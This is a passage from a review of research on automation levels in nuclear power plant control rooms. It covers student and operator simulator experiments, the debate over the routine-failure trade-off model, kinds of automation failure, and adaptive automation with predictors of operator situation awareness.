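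Schreck and colleagues report that the difference in gauge response times was statistically significant, while Watkins and colleagues describe it as a nonsignificant tendency. The students also responded faster in the main task under exception. For example, checking steps took an average of 4.7 seconds instead of 6.1.

These results may be compatible. Watkins and colleagues suggest that keeping track of the time allowed for a veto raised the students' workload. A countdown can make people work faster and feel hurried at the same time, so speed is a doubtful sign of low workload here. Not having to approve every step may also have given the students more time to look at the gauges.

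The difference between the levels was also small in practical terms. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), the students' average ratings stayed below 2 for every kind of step at both levels, so they were not close to being overloaded.

It is also uncertain whether automation caused this low workload. Schreck and colleagues compared the consent results with those of an earlier experiment at the same facility, in which students worked through a similar procedure without automation. Overall workload was 31 out of 100 without automation and 22 with it. But the students in the earlier experiment each worked in a crew of three and rated the demands of speaking at 67 out of 100, compared with 15 in the new one, so they may have found the work harder because they had to talk to each other. Mental demand hardly differed, at 39 without automation and 38 with it.

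The accounts also differ on whether the students in the new experiment had a crew. Schreck and colleagues say the students worked individually, while Watkins and colleagues say two researchers played the other crew members. The low rating for speaking suggests that any crew had little to discuss.

### Did the automation fail?

The automation gave a wrong answer in two checking steps in each scenario. It never stopped working, and the students never had to take over the plant. They only had to check the control or gauge and reject the wrong answer.

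Watkins and colleagues could have used the two wrong answers to compare how many errors people caught at each level of automation, but they measured performance only by response time. They also did not measure situation awareness.

The simulator would also have made a realistic takeover difficult. The NRC's facility has a full simulator of a pressurized water reactor, but for these experiments the researchers removed the physics so that every student would see the same events. This made comparisons fair, but it removed the plant behavior that an out-of-the-loop operator loses track of. A student could not let a water level drift, misjudge the cause and then deal with the consequences. The Idaho simulator had much less realistic controls, but its simulated process responded to what people did.

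### Catching the computer's mistakes

The NRC's next experiment, which Watkins and colleagues call Experiment 7, provides more evidence about wrong answers from the automation. Thirty-one students used only operation by consent, in a longer procedure of 45 steps. The 20 added steps imitated a change in reactor power, and the student had to decide whether the rate the automation proposed was above or below 50 megawatts a minute. The automation gave six wrong answers in each scenario.

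If a student did not operate the control in a response step within 10 seconds, the automation operated it. By strict definitions, that part of the procedure was closer to operation by exception than to operation by consent.

The experiment compared two ways to help students find controls and gauges. In one, a blue box marked the exact control or gauge. In the other, the box marked a larger area, and the student had to find the right control or gauge inside it. The larger box raised self-rated mental demand from 24 to 31 out of 100 but made no difference to overall workload or accuracy.

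Students got 94 percent of checking steps and 97 percent of power-change steps right. The computer's answers were wrong on 2 of the 17 checking steps and 2 of the 20 power-change steps, so someone who always accepted them would have scored 88 percent on checking and 90 percent on power changes. The students' higher scores mean they must have caught some of the errors. In the easier version, the scores imply that they caught at least 64 percent of the errors in checking steps and at least 84 percent in power-change steps.

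This is encouraging, but the errors were easy to check for, because a student could compare a proposed rate with 50 or look at a valve's indicator. The result is much less relevant to an operator who has to judge whether a computer has diagnosed the right fault.

The students did worse when they had to watch gauges. They were 83 percent accurate in detection steps, which required watching one gauge for five minutes, and they noticed only 58 percent of the low gauges in the second task. Yet they rated their overall workload at only 17 out of 100. Watkins and colleagues therefore question whether people in highly automated plants will have as much spare attention for other reactors as designers assume.

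That concern is reasonable, but the 58 percent is not an estimate of how a control room crew would perform. The students watched the twelve gauges without help from automation, they had no long experience with the panel, and missing a gauge had no effect on a plant. A real control room would normally have an alarm for an important reading. The experiment also had no manual condition, so it cannot show whether automation made the students worse at watching gauges.

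Watkins and colleagues also report that students relied on the automation in 94 percent of checking steps but only 47 percent of detection steps. These figures are not comparable. For checking and power-change steps, the formula counts every correct decision as reliance, including a decision to reject a wrong answer, so the reliance figures are identical to the accuracy figures. For detection steps, it counts only correct responses made through the procedure system, so a student who spotted the change and responded correctly on the panel would count as not relying on the automation.

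The finding on trust has a similar weakness. Students trusted the automation about equally in the easier and harder versions, and Watkins and colleagues infer that occasional errors did little to reduce trust. But both versions contained the same number of errors, so comparing them can't show how errors affect trust. Testing that would require a version without errors, or a measure of trust before and after an error.

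### Other results from nuclear simulators

Earlier experiments summarized by Watkins and colleagues had mixed results. Jou and colleagues (2009) found that automation reduced workload during a reactor shutdown but not during alarm resetting. Huang and colleagues (2006) found that automatic alarm resetting was faster and took less effort than manual resetting, but experienced operators preferred to do it by hand. Qing and colleagues (2021) found that emergency procedures with more automation reduced workload compared with paper ones but also reduced situation awareness.

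The last result is closest to what Endsley and Kiris found. Lower awareness is a reason to expect operators to do worse when they take over from the automation, but it doesn't show that they do.

The results of Yang and colleagues' 2026 steam generator experiment favored consensual operation and high automation. The result for consensual operation is consistent with the lower time pressure that students reported at the NRC's facility. But the best arrangement for running equipment may not be the best for recovering it, as the Idaho results for adaptable automation illustrate. Yang and colleagues' results can help in choosing an automation level for takeovers only to the extent that participants had to recover the steam generator after the automation failed.

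### Simplified reactors and a new testbed

Some researchers use microworlds, which are small models that keep some of the main relationships in a real system and leave out most of the detail, so that people without years of training can run a simulated reactor. The Rancor Microworld Simulator is one example. Hall and colleagues used a reactor microworld in a 2023 experiment, summarized by Watkins and colleagues, to compare three types of computerized procedure. The types with live plant data or built-in controls sometimes improved performance and reduced workload compared with plain text on a screen. These types are not levels of automation, so the experiment provides little evidence about takeovers.

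*A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes a way to use Rancor for that purpose. The testbed combines the simulator with a computerized procedure system and a virtual operator, software that serves as the automation and can carry out an operator's activities. Researchers can create different levels of automation by changing which activities the virtual operator performs, without building a new control system for each level.

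The 2025 paper's testbed could make some missing experiments practical, including one on automatic diagnosis with manual action, the combination that Choi and Kim's scale omits. Researchers could also have the virtual operator stop halfway through a procedure and measure how long people take to recover. The paper presents the testbed as a tool for such research and is not evidence about how people perform.

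### Can students stand in for reactor operators?

Licensed operators are scarce, and an experiment with a few crews may be too small to compare several levels of automation. Students are easier to recruit, and researchers can give them all the same training. The NRC therefore tested whether students respond to control room tasks the same way operators do.

According to Watkins and colleagues, earlier experiments at the NRC's facility compared students with former operators. The researchers chose simple tasks and gave the students panels with 43 percent fewer controls, so that the work would be about equally complex for both groups. The groups' workload responses were similar but differed in some details.

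This supports using students to study the workload of following written steps. Watkins and colleagues limit the argument to tasks that do not require a deep understanding of the reactor. A difficult takeover requires that understanding, because the operator has to explain conflicting readings and predict how the plant will respond. The evidence for using students is therefore weakest for difficult takeovers, where the out-of-the-loop problem is most serious.

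Using students as participants could bias the results in either direction. Students lack the operators' knowledge of the plant, so they may recover more slowly. But they have no manual skill to lose and have not spent years watching a system work correctly, so an experiment with students may miss two of the main causes of the out-of-the-loop problem. The NRC has no comparable evidence on trust from experienced operators, and trust may grow as people become familiar with a reliable system.

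Performance also improves quickly with practice. In the 2015 Idaho experiment, average time outside the limits after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day to 8.1 on the fourth, although everyone had trained beforehand. Le Blanc and colleagues averaged these daily figures across all levels of automation, so they do not show whether the difference between manual and automatic control also shrank. If it did, short experiments would exaggerate the problem for well-trained crews.

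Watkins and colleagues fairly point out, in defense of using students as participants, that operators of a new type of reactor will also lack experience with it, though those operators will still know much more about reactors than students do. The Idaho researchers recommended repeating their work with nuclear operators in a full-scale control room simulator. Licensed crews have taken part in automation experiments at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway, and these experiments are important evidence in the dispute over whether levels of automation predict performance.

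The table compares the Idaho and NRC experiments:

| Experiment | Participants | Simulator | Levels compared | Did the automation fail? | Did people have to take over? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2014 | 101 students | Imaginary chemical plant | Manual, intermediate, adaptable, automatic | Yes | Yes, but many had already lost control | No difference between intermediate and adaptable |
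| Idaho, 2015 (Le Blanc and colleagues) | 16 laboratory employees | Improved version of the same plant | The same four | Yes, or a pump lost flow | Yes, if the computer was running the pump | More automation gave better normal control but slower recovery |
| NRC Experiment 6 (Schreck and colleagues) | 45 students | Reactor panels without physics | Consent and exception | Two wrong answers per scenario | No | Faster responses but more time pressure under exception |
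| NRC Experiment 7 (Watkins and colleagues) | 31 students | Reactor panels without physics | Consent only | Six wrong answers per scenario | No | Good at simple checks, poor at watching extra gauges |

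## Do levels of automation predict how operators will perform?

In the 2015 Idaho experiment, more automation improved control during routine operation but slowed recovery after a fault. Researchers call this pattern the routine-failure trade-off, or the "lumberjack model" because taller trees fall harder. The model predicts that as automation increases, routine performance improves and workload drops, but situation awareness and performance during automation failures get worse.

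If the model were reliable, designers could predict roughly how much a given level of automation would impair operators' performance when they have to take over. Laboratory experiments support the model on average. Two researchers looked for the predicted trade-off in licensed reactor crews and did not find it, and specialists have argued about their results ever since.

### The trade-off in 18 experiments

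Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tested the model in 2014 with a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier research. It covered 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The degree of automation combines how many stages of a task a machine takes part in with how much of each stage it does.

This measure cannot rank two designs if one automates more of an early stage, such as diagnosis, and the other automates more of a later stage, such as choosing a response. None of the 18 experiments compared two such designs, although a control room designer may well have to choose between them.

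Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each one and treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. Tau is +1 if a measure rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it falls with every increase, and 0 if there is no consistent pattern.

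| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Effect of more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the main task | 16 | +0.51 | Better |
| Manual performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 | Lower |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Worse |

The benefit to routine performance is the best supported of these results. The workload trend did not reach the critical value listed for it. Awareness declined with automation in five experiments, did not change in four and improved in two, including Endsley and Kaber's experiment with the colored boxes. The awareness measure also included some errors, such as following bad advice, on the assumption that people who make them have lost awareness.

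Tau describes only the order of the results, not their size. An experiment with two levels scores −1 whether recovery took a second longer or a minute longer, provided the difference was significant. A designer therefore cannot tell from an average of −0.34 whether 10 minutes is enough time for an operator to find a leak.

The drawbacks seemed to appear mainly when automation selected actions as well as analyzing information. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average tau for manual performance after a failure was −0.90, but this figure is much less solid than it looks because only two of the six measured such performance. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing actions themselves helps operators stay aware, which is close to Endsley and Kiris's passive-processing explanation.

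They found no intermediate degree of automation that avoided the trade-off. They advised only that people stay involved in choosing and carrying out actions if manual recovery matters. On Choi and Kim's scale for procedure systems, that boundary would fall between alerts (Level 2) and recommendations (Level 3), one level below the tipping point Choi and Kim give.

### Kaber's doubts

David Kaber, who built the ten-level scale with Endsley, criticized level models in a 2018 position paper. He noted that experiments on levels of automation often produced conflicting results and that models based on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. Trust and teamwork probably affect their behavior too. Kaber still wanted to keep the models, because designers found them useful and had nothing better, but he called for more detailed ones.

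Wickens (2017) replied in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that simplifying the trade-off model in some ways and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology thought Kaber had not gone far enough. In their own reply, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they argued that more detail would not fix a concept that had predicted poorly for decades. A more detailed model would need more data on human performance, and they doubted that anyone would ever collect enough.

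Jamieson and Skraaning also pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis had used participants other than students. Three of those four measured awareness, and none found that automation affected it. Routine performance improved with automation in one of the four, got worse in another and did not change in the other two. They accept that the trade-off may hold for simple tasks that a student can learn in a few hours.

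Their reading of those four experiments depends on treating "no significant difference" as "no difference". Endsley, replying in 2024, noted that one experiment had six participants in each condition and another had three. The trends in both pointed toward the trade-off. If automation had no effect, trends at least that strong would arise by chance 16 percent of the time in the first and 7 percent in the second. These experiments are too small to contradict the model, but they don't support it much either.

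Jamieson and Skraaning add that some practitioners have tried using levels of automation and given them up. Several airlines based policies on a fixed ranking but dropped it because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit a single ranking. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. This is evidence that a single ranking describes complicated equipment badly, but it is weaker evidence about the trade-off, since an airline could abandon the ranking and still find that its pilots recover slowly when the automation fails.

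### The road to the Halden result

In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) describe four older Halden Reactor Project studies that they reanalyzed, two of which were exploratory.

In the first study, from 1998, three experts had classified six simulated reactor scenarios as involving high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to check the classification by counting the controllers, protection systems and automatic sequences in each scenario and measuring how long they were active. They could justify almost any classification, depending on the formula they used. This is a good argument against assigning a single level of automation to a whole plant or scenario. It applies less well to a single piece of software, such as a procedure system, because a designer can list its functions.

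In the second experiment, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50 percent power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers expected operators to fall out of the loop. They searched the data for unusually poor awareness or performance, had process experts watch the crews, and identified 17 probable cases. After examining these cases more closely, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. But the experiment did not vary the level of automation, so it cannot show whether crews would have done better with less automation.

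The other two studies, both from 2002, did vary the degree of automation in a computerized procedure system. One used a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient without changing awareness, workload or performance after a failure. This result favors automation, but the experiment was weak. The participants worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system, and the reported statistics suggest there were only six of them. The slides also describe them as licensed operators in one place and as mostly engineers in another.

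The last study started the dispute. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) used it as a direct test of the lumberjack model.

### Eight crews and a stuck valve

Eight crews of three licensed operators worked on a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant and its control room. Each crew completed four scenarios, one with manual procedures and one at each of three higher degrees of automation.

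A scenario began with about half an hour of testing the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 small pilot valves. One of them failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The computerized procedure could not continue because the conditions for its next step were not met. The crew was expected to close a block valve in the same line. Later, a disturbance and then a reactor trip made the relief system operate again, and each time the crew had to deal with the faulty valve before the plant lost too much coolant. A stuck relief valve was also the central fault at Three Mile Island, although these crews had a chance to discover it during a test.

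Jamieson and Skraaning found that situation awareness improved as the degree of automation rose, the opposite of what the model predicts. The degree of automation accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in awareness scores. It had no significant effect on workload or on how the crews handled the failure.

One result did fit the model. The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty at higher degrees of automation, according to Jamieson and Skraaning's slides.

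### Was it a fair test?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who support the model, published the first criticism in 2020. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* raised five objections, and Endsley later agreed with four.

Wickens and colleagues argued that a proper test requires the automation itself to fail, for example by recommending a wrong step or becoming unavailable. In the stuck-valve scenario, the procedure system kept working, so a more automated system might have helped the crew manage the fault. Endsley disagreed, saying the scenario was realistic because many real failures of automation resemble it.

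Endsley seems right about that. The controller that hides a growing leak also works as designed, and a definition that excluded it would leave out one of the clearest ways for an operator to lose track of a plant. But Wickens and colleagues identified a limit of the result. The crews never had to catch a computer error, so the experiment does not show how they would respond if the procedure system identified the wrong steam generator.

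The awareness finding is the weakest part of the study. After each scenario, the operators rated how important eight plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley adds that a questionnaire at the end can miss confusion that the crew had already resolved. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that freezing a simulation to ask questions disrupts realistic work, and that the crews had dealt with the valve throughout the scenario and would remember it. Both replies are reasonable, but a rating of importance still doesn't measure what an operator knew at the moment of failure.

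The sample was also small. With eight crews, a simple comparison between two levels of automation has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is at least about 1.2 times its standard deviation across crews. If the effect of automation on response time had a standard deviation of 60 seconds across crews, the experiment would often miss an average delay of less than about 70 seconds, which could matter a great deal with a relief valve open.

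Jamieson and Skraaning answered this objection by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. They calculated that this gave them a 94 percent chance of detecting an effect, but they still found none in response time or task performance. A large effect is therefore unlikely in this kind of task. However, the 94 percent figure assumes an effect of a certain size, so a smaller delay is still possible.

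Endsley also suspected that the crews had learned what to expect, because every scenario involved a relief valve that stuck open. Skraaning and Jamieson point out that they randomized the order of the conditions, and some crews never found the block valve solution or failed to apply it again. Randomization keeps practice from systematically favoring one level of automation, but it can't make later failures as surprising as the first, and surprise is a large part of the out-of-the-loop problem.

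Wickens and colleagues have two remaining objections. First, the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could test only the costs that the model predicts, not the benefits. Second, they think Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' own reports of difficulty. Skraaning and Jamieson say the operators may just have found the new automation unfamiliar. As in the Idaho experiment, operators' opinions may be a poor guide to how well they recover.

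In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), their reply to Wickens and colleagues, Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion that designers lack evidence for the model in complex work. Wickens and colleagues had asked only that the question be left open until others had run similar experiments.

### Chance, accidents and burden of proof

The objections reflect a disagreement about what the model claims. Skraaning and Jamieson treat it as a universal prediction, so a realistic experiment that finds no effect counts against it. Endsley interprets it as a probabilistic claim that automation makes out-of-the-loop failures more likely, by an amount that depends on competing tasks, displays, training and other conditions.

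Endsley's version is more plausible but less useful to a designer. If the effect can disappear when the display is good or the crew has no competing task, a designer can predict little from the level of automation without also knowing about the display and the crew's other tasks.

Endsley also cites 26 aviation accidents and incidents collected by Gawron, and classifies 58 percent of them as involving out-of-the-loop or awareness problems. This is strong evidence that experienced professionals have the problem outside the laboratory. It does not show that the problem grows with each level of automation, because a list of accidents leaves out the flights on which the same automation worked or the crew recovered easily.

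Other realistic research supports the workload half of the trade-off. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. studied a complex control setting outside the nuclear industry and found that perceived workload fell as automation increased, during both normal operation and disruptions. Performance varied least between participants at the highest level of automation. Balfe et al. also thought a middle level could provide much of the benefit at a lower cost.

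### What a crew changes

Most laboratory experiments test one person at a time, whereas a reactor crew has several people who are supposed to check one another. This may explain some of the difference between the students' and operators' results.

*Experiments performed in Halden simulators* (Bye, 2020) describes a study of a computerized procedure system that sometimes evaluated plant conditions wrongly. It marked some satisfied requirements with a red cross and some unsatisfied ones with a green check mark. Unlicensed participants at a training center noticed the false crosses but missed the false check marks. Missing a false check mark is the more dangerous mistake, because a check mark gives the operator no reason to stop.

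In a follow-up at a nuclear plant's training simulator, the crew checked everything, as the plant's rules of conduct required and as they had trained to do. The same software, at the same level of automation, could therefore look dangerous or fairly safe depending on who used it and under what rules. The follow-up does not isolate the cause, because the crew differed from the earlier participants in both experience and working habits. Bye also asks how this checking affects workload, and cites research in which confirming computerized steps added to the shift supervisor's burden.

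Teamwork can matter more in hard situations than in easy ones. In another Halden study that Bye summarizes, crews rated better at thinking together diagnosed a complex accident faster, with a correlation of −0.60 between rating and diagnosis time. In a standard version of the accident, the correlation was almost zero. If a study compared automation levels using only a few crews, differences in teamwork could easily look like an effect of automation, or hide a real one, unless every crew worked at every level.

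### Automation seldom just stops

The disagreement over the stuck valve led Skraaning and Jamieson to ask what researchers mean by "automation failure". In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), they argue that definitions can be too narrow or too broad to explain human performance, and they test the narrow definition against three aviation events.

Their classification separates two kinds of technical failure. In an elementary failure, the automatic system itself breaks because it loses power, its hardware malfunctions or its program contains an error. In a systemic failure, each part may work as designed, but the automation as a whole performs poorly because of its inputs, its surroundings or other automatic systems. The classification also has separate categories for poor interaction between people and automation and for human and organizational mistakes.

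The two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX are an example of systemic failure. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, writes that the automation worked as designed but became uncontrollable when it received unreliable input. A feedwater controller that closes a valve because its level instrument reads falsely high fails in the same way on a smaller scale.

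Skraaning lists several ways this could happen in a reactor. Automation could hide a failed component by compensating for it, continue toward its usual goal without detecting that part of the plant no longer works, or operate in conditions its designers never allowed for. Two automatic systems could also work against each other. For example, one controller might add water to a tank to hold its level while another drains the tank to hold a pressure, and the screen for each would show it working normally in automatic.

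An operator facing an elementary failure often has a clear starting point, as the students did when the computer stopped in Endsley and Kaber's experiment, but a systemic failure may not provide one. The operator has to suspect a system that seems to be working, work out which input or interaction is wrong, and decide how much of the automation to switch off. If the operator switches off only one of two conflicting controllers, the other may push the plant further from where it should be.

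Most experiments therefore measure the wrong part of a takeover, or only its last part. When Kanaan and Donmez sorted the failures in automated-driving experiments into Skraaning and Jamieson's categories, they found only two studies with a systemic failure. People who recover well when automation suddenly stops may still fail to notice a controller that is steadily doing the wrong thing.

Endsley fairly objects to the classification because nobody has shown that people respond differently to the kinds of failure it distinguishes. If they don't, the distinction matters to engineers but does not help predict how operators will take over. Skraaning and Jamieson accept that the evidence is missing and have begun to look for it. Skraaning describes experiments on a simulated small modular reactor in which automation keeps working toward its set goals while hiding faults in the plant. These experiments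 may reveal more about failures than the 2002 study did, but less about crews, because the participants work alone.

### What a designer can take from this

For a designer choosing between a procedure system that only displays live data with alerts and one that also recommends actions, the meta-analysis is a reason to examine the recommendations carefully, because the drawbacks of automation may begin there. The Halden result is evidence against rejecting recommendations for that reason alone. Neither result provides an estimate of how many seconds a licensed crew would lose.

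Jamieson and Skraaning warn that relying on level models could lead designers to build unsafe systems. The danger is greatest if a designer assumes that a middle level ensures operators will stay in the loop. A level still describes who is supposed to act, and a designer needs to decide that before choosing what to test.

The test should be based on failures that could happen at the plant. For a broken steam generator tube, one such failure is a faulty radiation monitor that makes the computer identify the wrong generator. Crews could face that scenario with each version of the software, after enough normal operation to get used to it being right. No crew should face the same fault twice, because it would know what to look for the second time.

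With so few licensed crews available, the average difference between the two versions may remain uncertain, but the designer can still compare each crew's recovery time with the time the plant allows. If the damaged steam generator would overfill in 20 minutes and one crew in eight needs 25, the design has a problem at either level of automation.

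## What helps operators stay able to take over?

If tests show that crews recover too slowly from a failure, a designer can change how much the automation does, when it acts, what the screens show, or how the crew practices. Researchers largely agree on what to recommend. In *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us*, Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reviewed research on function allocation, which means deciding whether people, automation, passive features or a mixture should perform each plant function. Of the 123 papers they selected, 111 discussed ways to keep people in the loop. Most of these recommended moderate automation, and all 111 favored allocations that change during operation over fixed ones.

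### Why so many papers agree

The reviewers, all NRC staff, wanted to know whether methods had improved since the NRC published its main research on the subject in 1983. They searched three databases for 64 keywords and found 8,729 sources after removing duplicates. They narrowed these to 2,088 by title, 638 by abstract, and 164 by skimming the full texts. After reading more closely and checking the papers' reference lists for missed sources, they had 123.

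The review carefully counted what researchers recommend, but it is a weaker guide to what works because it counts proposals and experiments equally. About 39 percent of the papers were purely qualitative, describing ways to divide work without measuring the results. Most of these built on Sheridan and Verplank's scale or on the four-stage model of Parasuraman and colleagues, so some of their agreement comes from these shared sources. The reviewers also left out research on driving, which includes many experiments on takeovers, because a driver's tasks differ too much from a reactor operator's.

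An experiment in which people recover faster with one design than with another is better evidence than papers recommending that design. Such experiments are rare. O'Hara and Higgins (2020) looked for specific tests of whether changing the level of automation during operation helps people deal with automation failures, and found only one, as they report in *Adaptive Automation*, an earlier report for the NRC.

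### What counts as moderate?

Dickerson and colleagues define moderate automation as operation by consent or by exception (levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale). The idea is that operators stay engaged and keep their skills because they still judge each decision, while the computer does the routine work.

Two experiments that O'Hara and Higgins describe should make designers cautious about this definition. In the first, from 2001, students managed an environmental control system using a fault-management program. At its lowest level, the program guided them in finding a fault. At the middle level, it diagnosed the fault and recommended actions. At the highest level, it also carried them out unless the student objected within 45 seconds. In 10 percent of the trials the program gave no help, and the students coped better if they had been working at the lowest level.

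The second experiment, by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2008), used a simulated spacecraft life-support system. At the highest of its four levels, the computer diagnosed a fault and acted once the participant approved. Participants showed some evidence of losing manual skill at this level. At every level with automation, they followed wrong advice about half the time.

Operation by exception was the highest level of automation in the first experiment, and operation by consent was the highest in the second. A designer who chose either because it is moderate on a ten-level scale could end up with the level at which these participants recovered worst or lost skill. The results fit better with the meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, in which the drawbacks seemed to begin once automation selected actions.

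Staying below that point has a cost. In the spacecraft experiment, any automation improved performance, and more of it improved performance further.

### Changing the level during operation

Adaptive automation varies the level of automation with the operators' workload. The computer does more when operators are overloaded and less when they have little to do, which gives them practice.

In most of the experiments that O'Hara and Higgins reviewed, people performed better with adaptive automation while it was working. In a 2009 experiment, students supervised unmanned aircraft and ground vehicles with no help, with constant help in recognizing targets, or with help that started only when they began to miss changes on a map. They noticed the most changes and reported the lowest workload with the adaptive help, although their situation awareness was no better than with constant help.

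Evidence about failures and surprises is less favorable. In a 2010 experiment, students controlling three unmanned aircraft tracked more targets when they could choose among more levels of automation, but they were not significantly better at handling an event the automation could not. Participants in Idaho's 2015 experiment recovered from faults more slowly when they could choose how much of the plant to automate than when they approved each correction.

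Something has to trigger each change of level. The examples in this table are invented, while the costs come from O'Hara and Higgins:

| Trigger | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's command | A supervisor hands a long sequence of valve movements to the computer | Giving the command takes effort when the crew may already be busy |
| Operator's performance | The computer takes over after an operator misses a step | Performance has to get worse before help arrives |
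| Operator's condition | Sensors suggest that an operator is overloaded | Body signals change quickly, and movement interferes with them |
| Plant condition or event | A reactor trip switches the automation to another level | The change may surprise or distract the crew |

Operators generally prefer to command changes in automation themselves, and most papers in the NRC staff's review also favored this. An automatic trigger can help an operator who doesn't realize that help is needed, but it also gives operators a new way to fall out of the loop. If the computer takes over feedwater control for a busy ten minutes and then gives it back, the operator has to take over again and find out which valves have moved and why.

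People may also resist a machine that overrides them. In a 2014 driving-simulator experiment, a system that took over the steering was the most effective at avoiding collisions, but drivers found it less acceptable than a system that warned them or stiffened the steering wheel.

A badly chosen threshold can make an automatic trigger unstable. Suppose the computer takes over a task when an operator's performance score falls below 70 and returns it when the score rises above 70. The computer's help raises the score, so the operator gets the task back. The score then falls, and the computer takes over again. The task could switch back and forth every few seconds. A short delay before each switch or separate thresholds, such as 60 for taking the task and 80 for returning it, would prevent some of this, but both make help arrive later.

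### Adaptive systems for reactors

General Electric's Advanced Boiling Water Reactor has an adaptive system for normal operations. Operators choose whether to work manually, get guidance from the computer or let it act. If the system detects an abnormal condition, such as a reactor trip, it returns to manual. The separate safety systems still work automatically, but the crew has to take over the rest of the work just as a disturbance begins.

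O'Hara and Higgins describe more automation under high workload as a goal of adaptive automation, but they also suggest that operators choose less of it during critical events, to stay in the loop. These recommendations conflict in an emergency, which is usually both a critical event and a time of high workload. A system triggered by workload would then take on more of the work, and the experiments they review don't settle which recommendation should take priority.

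The Halden project has tried adaptive procedures with operators. Bisio and Bloch (2023), in *Impact of Adaptive Automation for Supporting Operation in a Nuclear Power Plant*, observed operators using a prototype during a normal operating procedure and found that they accepted it well. Fernandes, Bisio and Bye (2024) report in *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms* that the prototype ran most of the procedure itself. When a disturbance interfered with a step, it stopped and showed the operator what it had detected. Operators liked this and the help with long sequences, but they tended to take back control of the more critical sequences.

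At first, most operators checked the prototype against a paper copy of the procedure. They stopped once they saw that it worked as expected and that the screen showed the information they needed. In a second round, operators got to know the system as a group beforehand, and none used the paper. Fernandes and colleagues interpret this as trust developing faster. It could also be an early sign of complacency, since an operator who puts the paper away loses an independent way to catch the computer's mistakes.

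The Halden work shows that operators are willing to use such a system, and that stopping at a disturbance can help them diagnose it. The work was exploratory and did not compare how fast operators recovered with and without adaptation. Fernandes and colleagues call the benefits of adaptive automation a working hypothesis. They plan to build prototypes for emergency procedures and measure how operators perform with them.

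### What NRC reviewers lack

The U.S. NRC's guidance on adaptive control rooms has gaps. Higgins, O'Hara and Hughes (2022) checked the relevant guidelines one by one in *Safety Evaluations of Adaptive Automation*, but judged those for monitoring adequate. These guidelines call for displays that show operators who is responsible for what, when a change is coming, why it is happening and when it has taken place.

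The main guidelines for control rooms do not address several other decisions:

- how many different ways of dividing the work a system should have
- how long each one should last before the next change
- which triggers suit which tasks, and where to set their thresholds
- how operators can override a change that they did not request.

A supplement advises designers to take care with the triggers for switching between levels of automation, because a switch can disturb the operator's work, but it does not explain how to choose them. Reviewers can therefore check whether a change is properly announced on screen, but they have no specific criteria for deciding whether it should happen. The guidance on function allocation has a similar gap because it lists only fixed levels of automation.

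The January 2026 revision of the guidelines probably left these gaps. The gaps matter less for systems that change only on an operator's command, which O'Hara and Higgins expected reactor designers to use in the near term.

### Can a computer tell when an operator has lost track?

A loss of situation awareness would be the trigger that best fits the out-of-the-loop problem. SAGAT cannot detect this loss in a working reactor because the method requires freezing a simulation to question the operators. Researchers have instead tried to estimate awareness from body signals and working conditions.

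Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025), in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, recorded the brain activity, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and skin conductance of 31 people who performed four flight tasks at once. (The Endsley here is Tristan, not Mica.) They stopped the simulation twelve times and asked 18 questions each time. Then they tested how well a model using the signals predicted people's scores on the questions in data they had not used to build it. Their measure, Q², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average.

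The result was 0.36 for overall awareness, 0.14 for perception, 0.26 for projection and 0.00 for comprehension. The signals therefore carry some information about awareness, but they did not predict comprehension, the part that Endsley and Kiris found to suffer under automation.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamic Bayesian and Machine Learning Framework for Quantitative Evaluation and Prediction*, built a model for nuclear operators from 212 reports of events at Chinese plants between 2007 and 2021. Five experts rated each event on 11 factors that affect awareness, including training, stress, teamwork and task complexity. Experts also judged how much each factor matters. Chen and colleagues used these ratings and judgments to build a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that changes from one period to the next. The network updates its estimates of stress and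 attention using measurements of skin conductance and pupil size.

They tested the model on 41 people, 33 of them licensed operators, who worked in small teams on a simulated steam generator tube rupture lasting about 25 minutes. The model's estimates stayed close to the participants' SAGAT scores:

| Stage of the accident | Model's estimate | SAGAT score |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.776 | 0.791 |
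| Fault recognition | 0.769 | 0.785 |
| Start of recovery | 0.764 | 0.781 |
| Stabilization | 0.762 | 0.778 |

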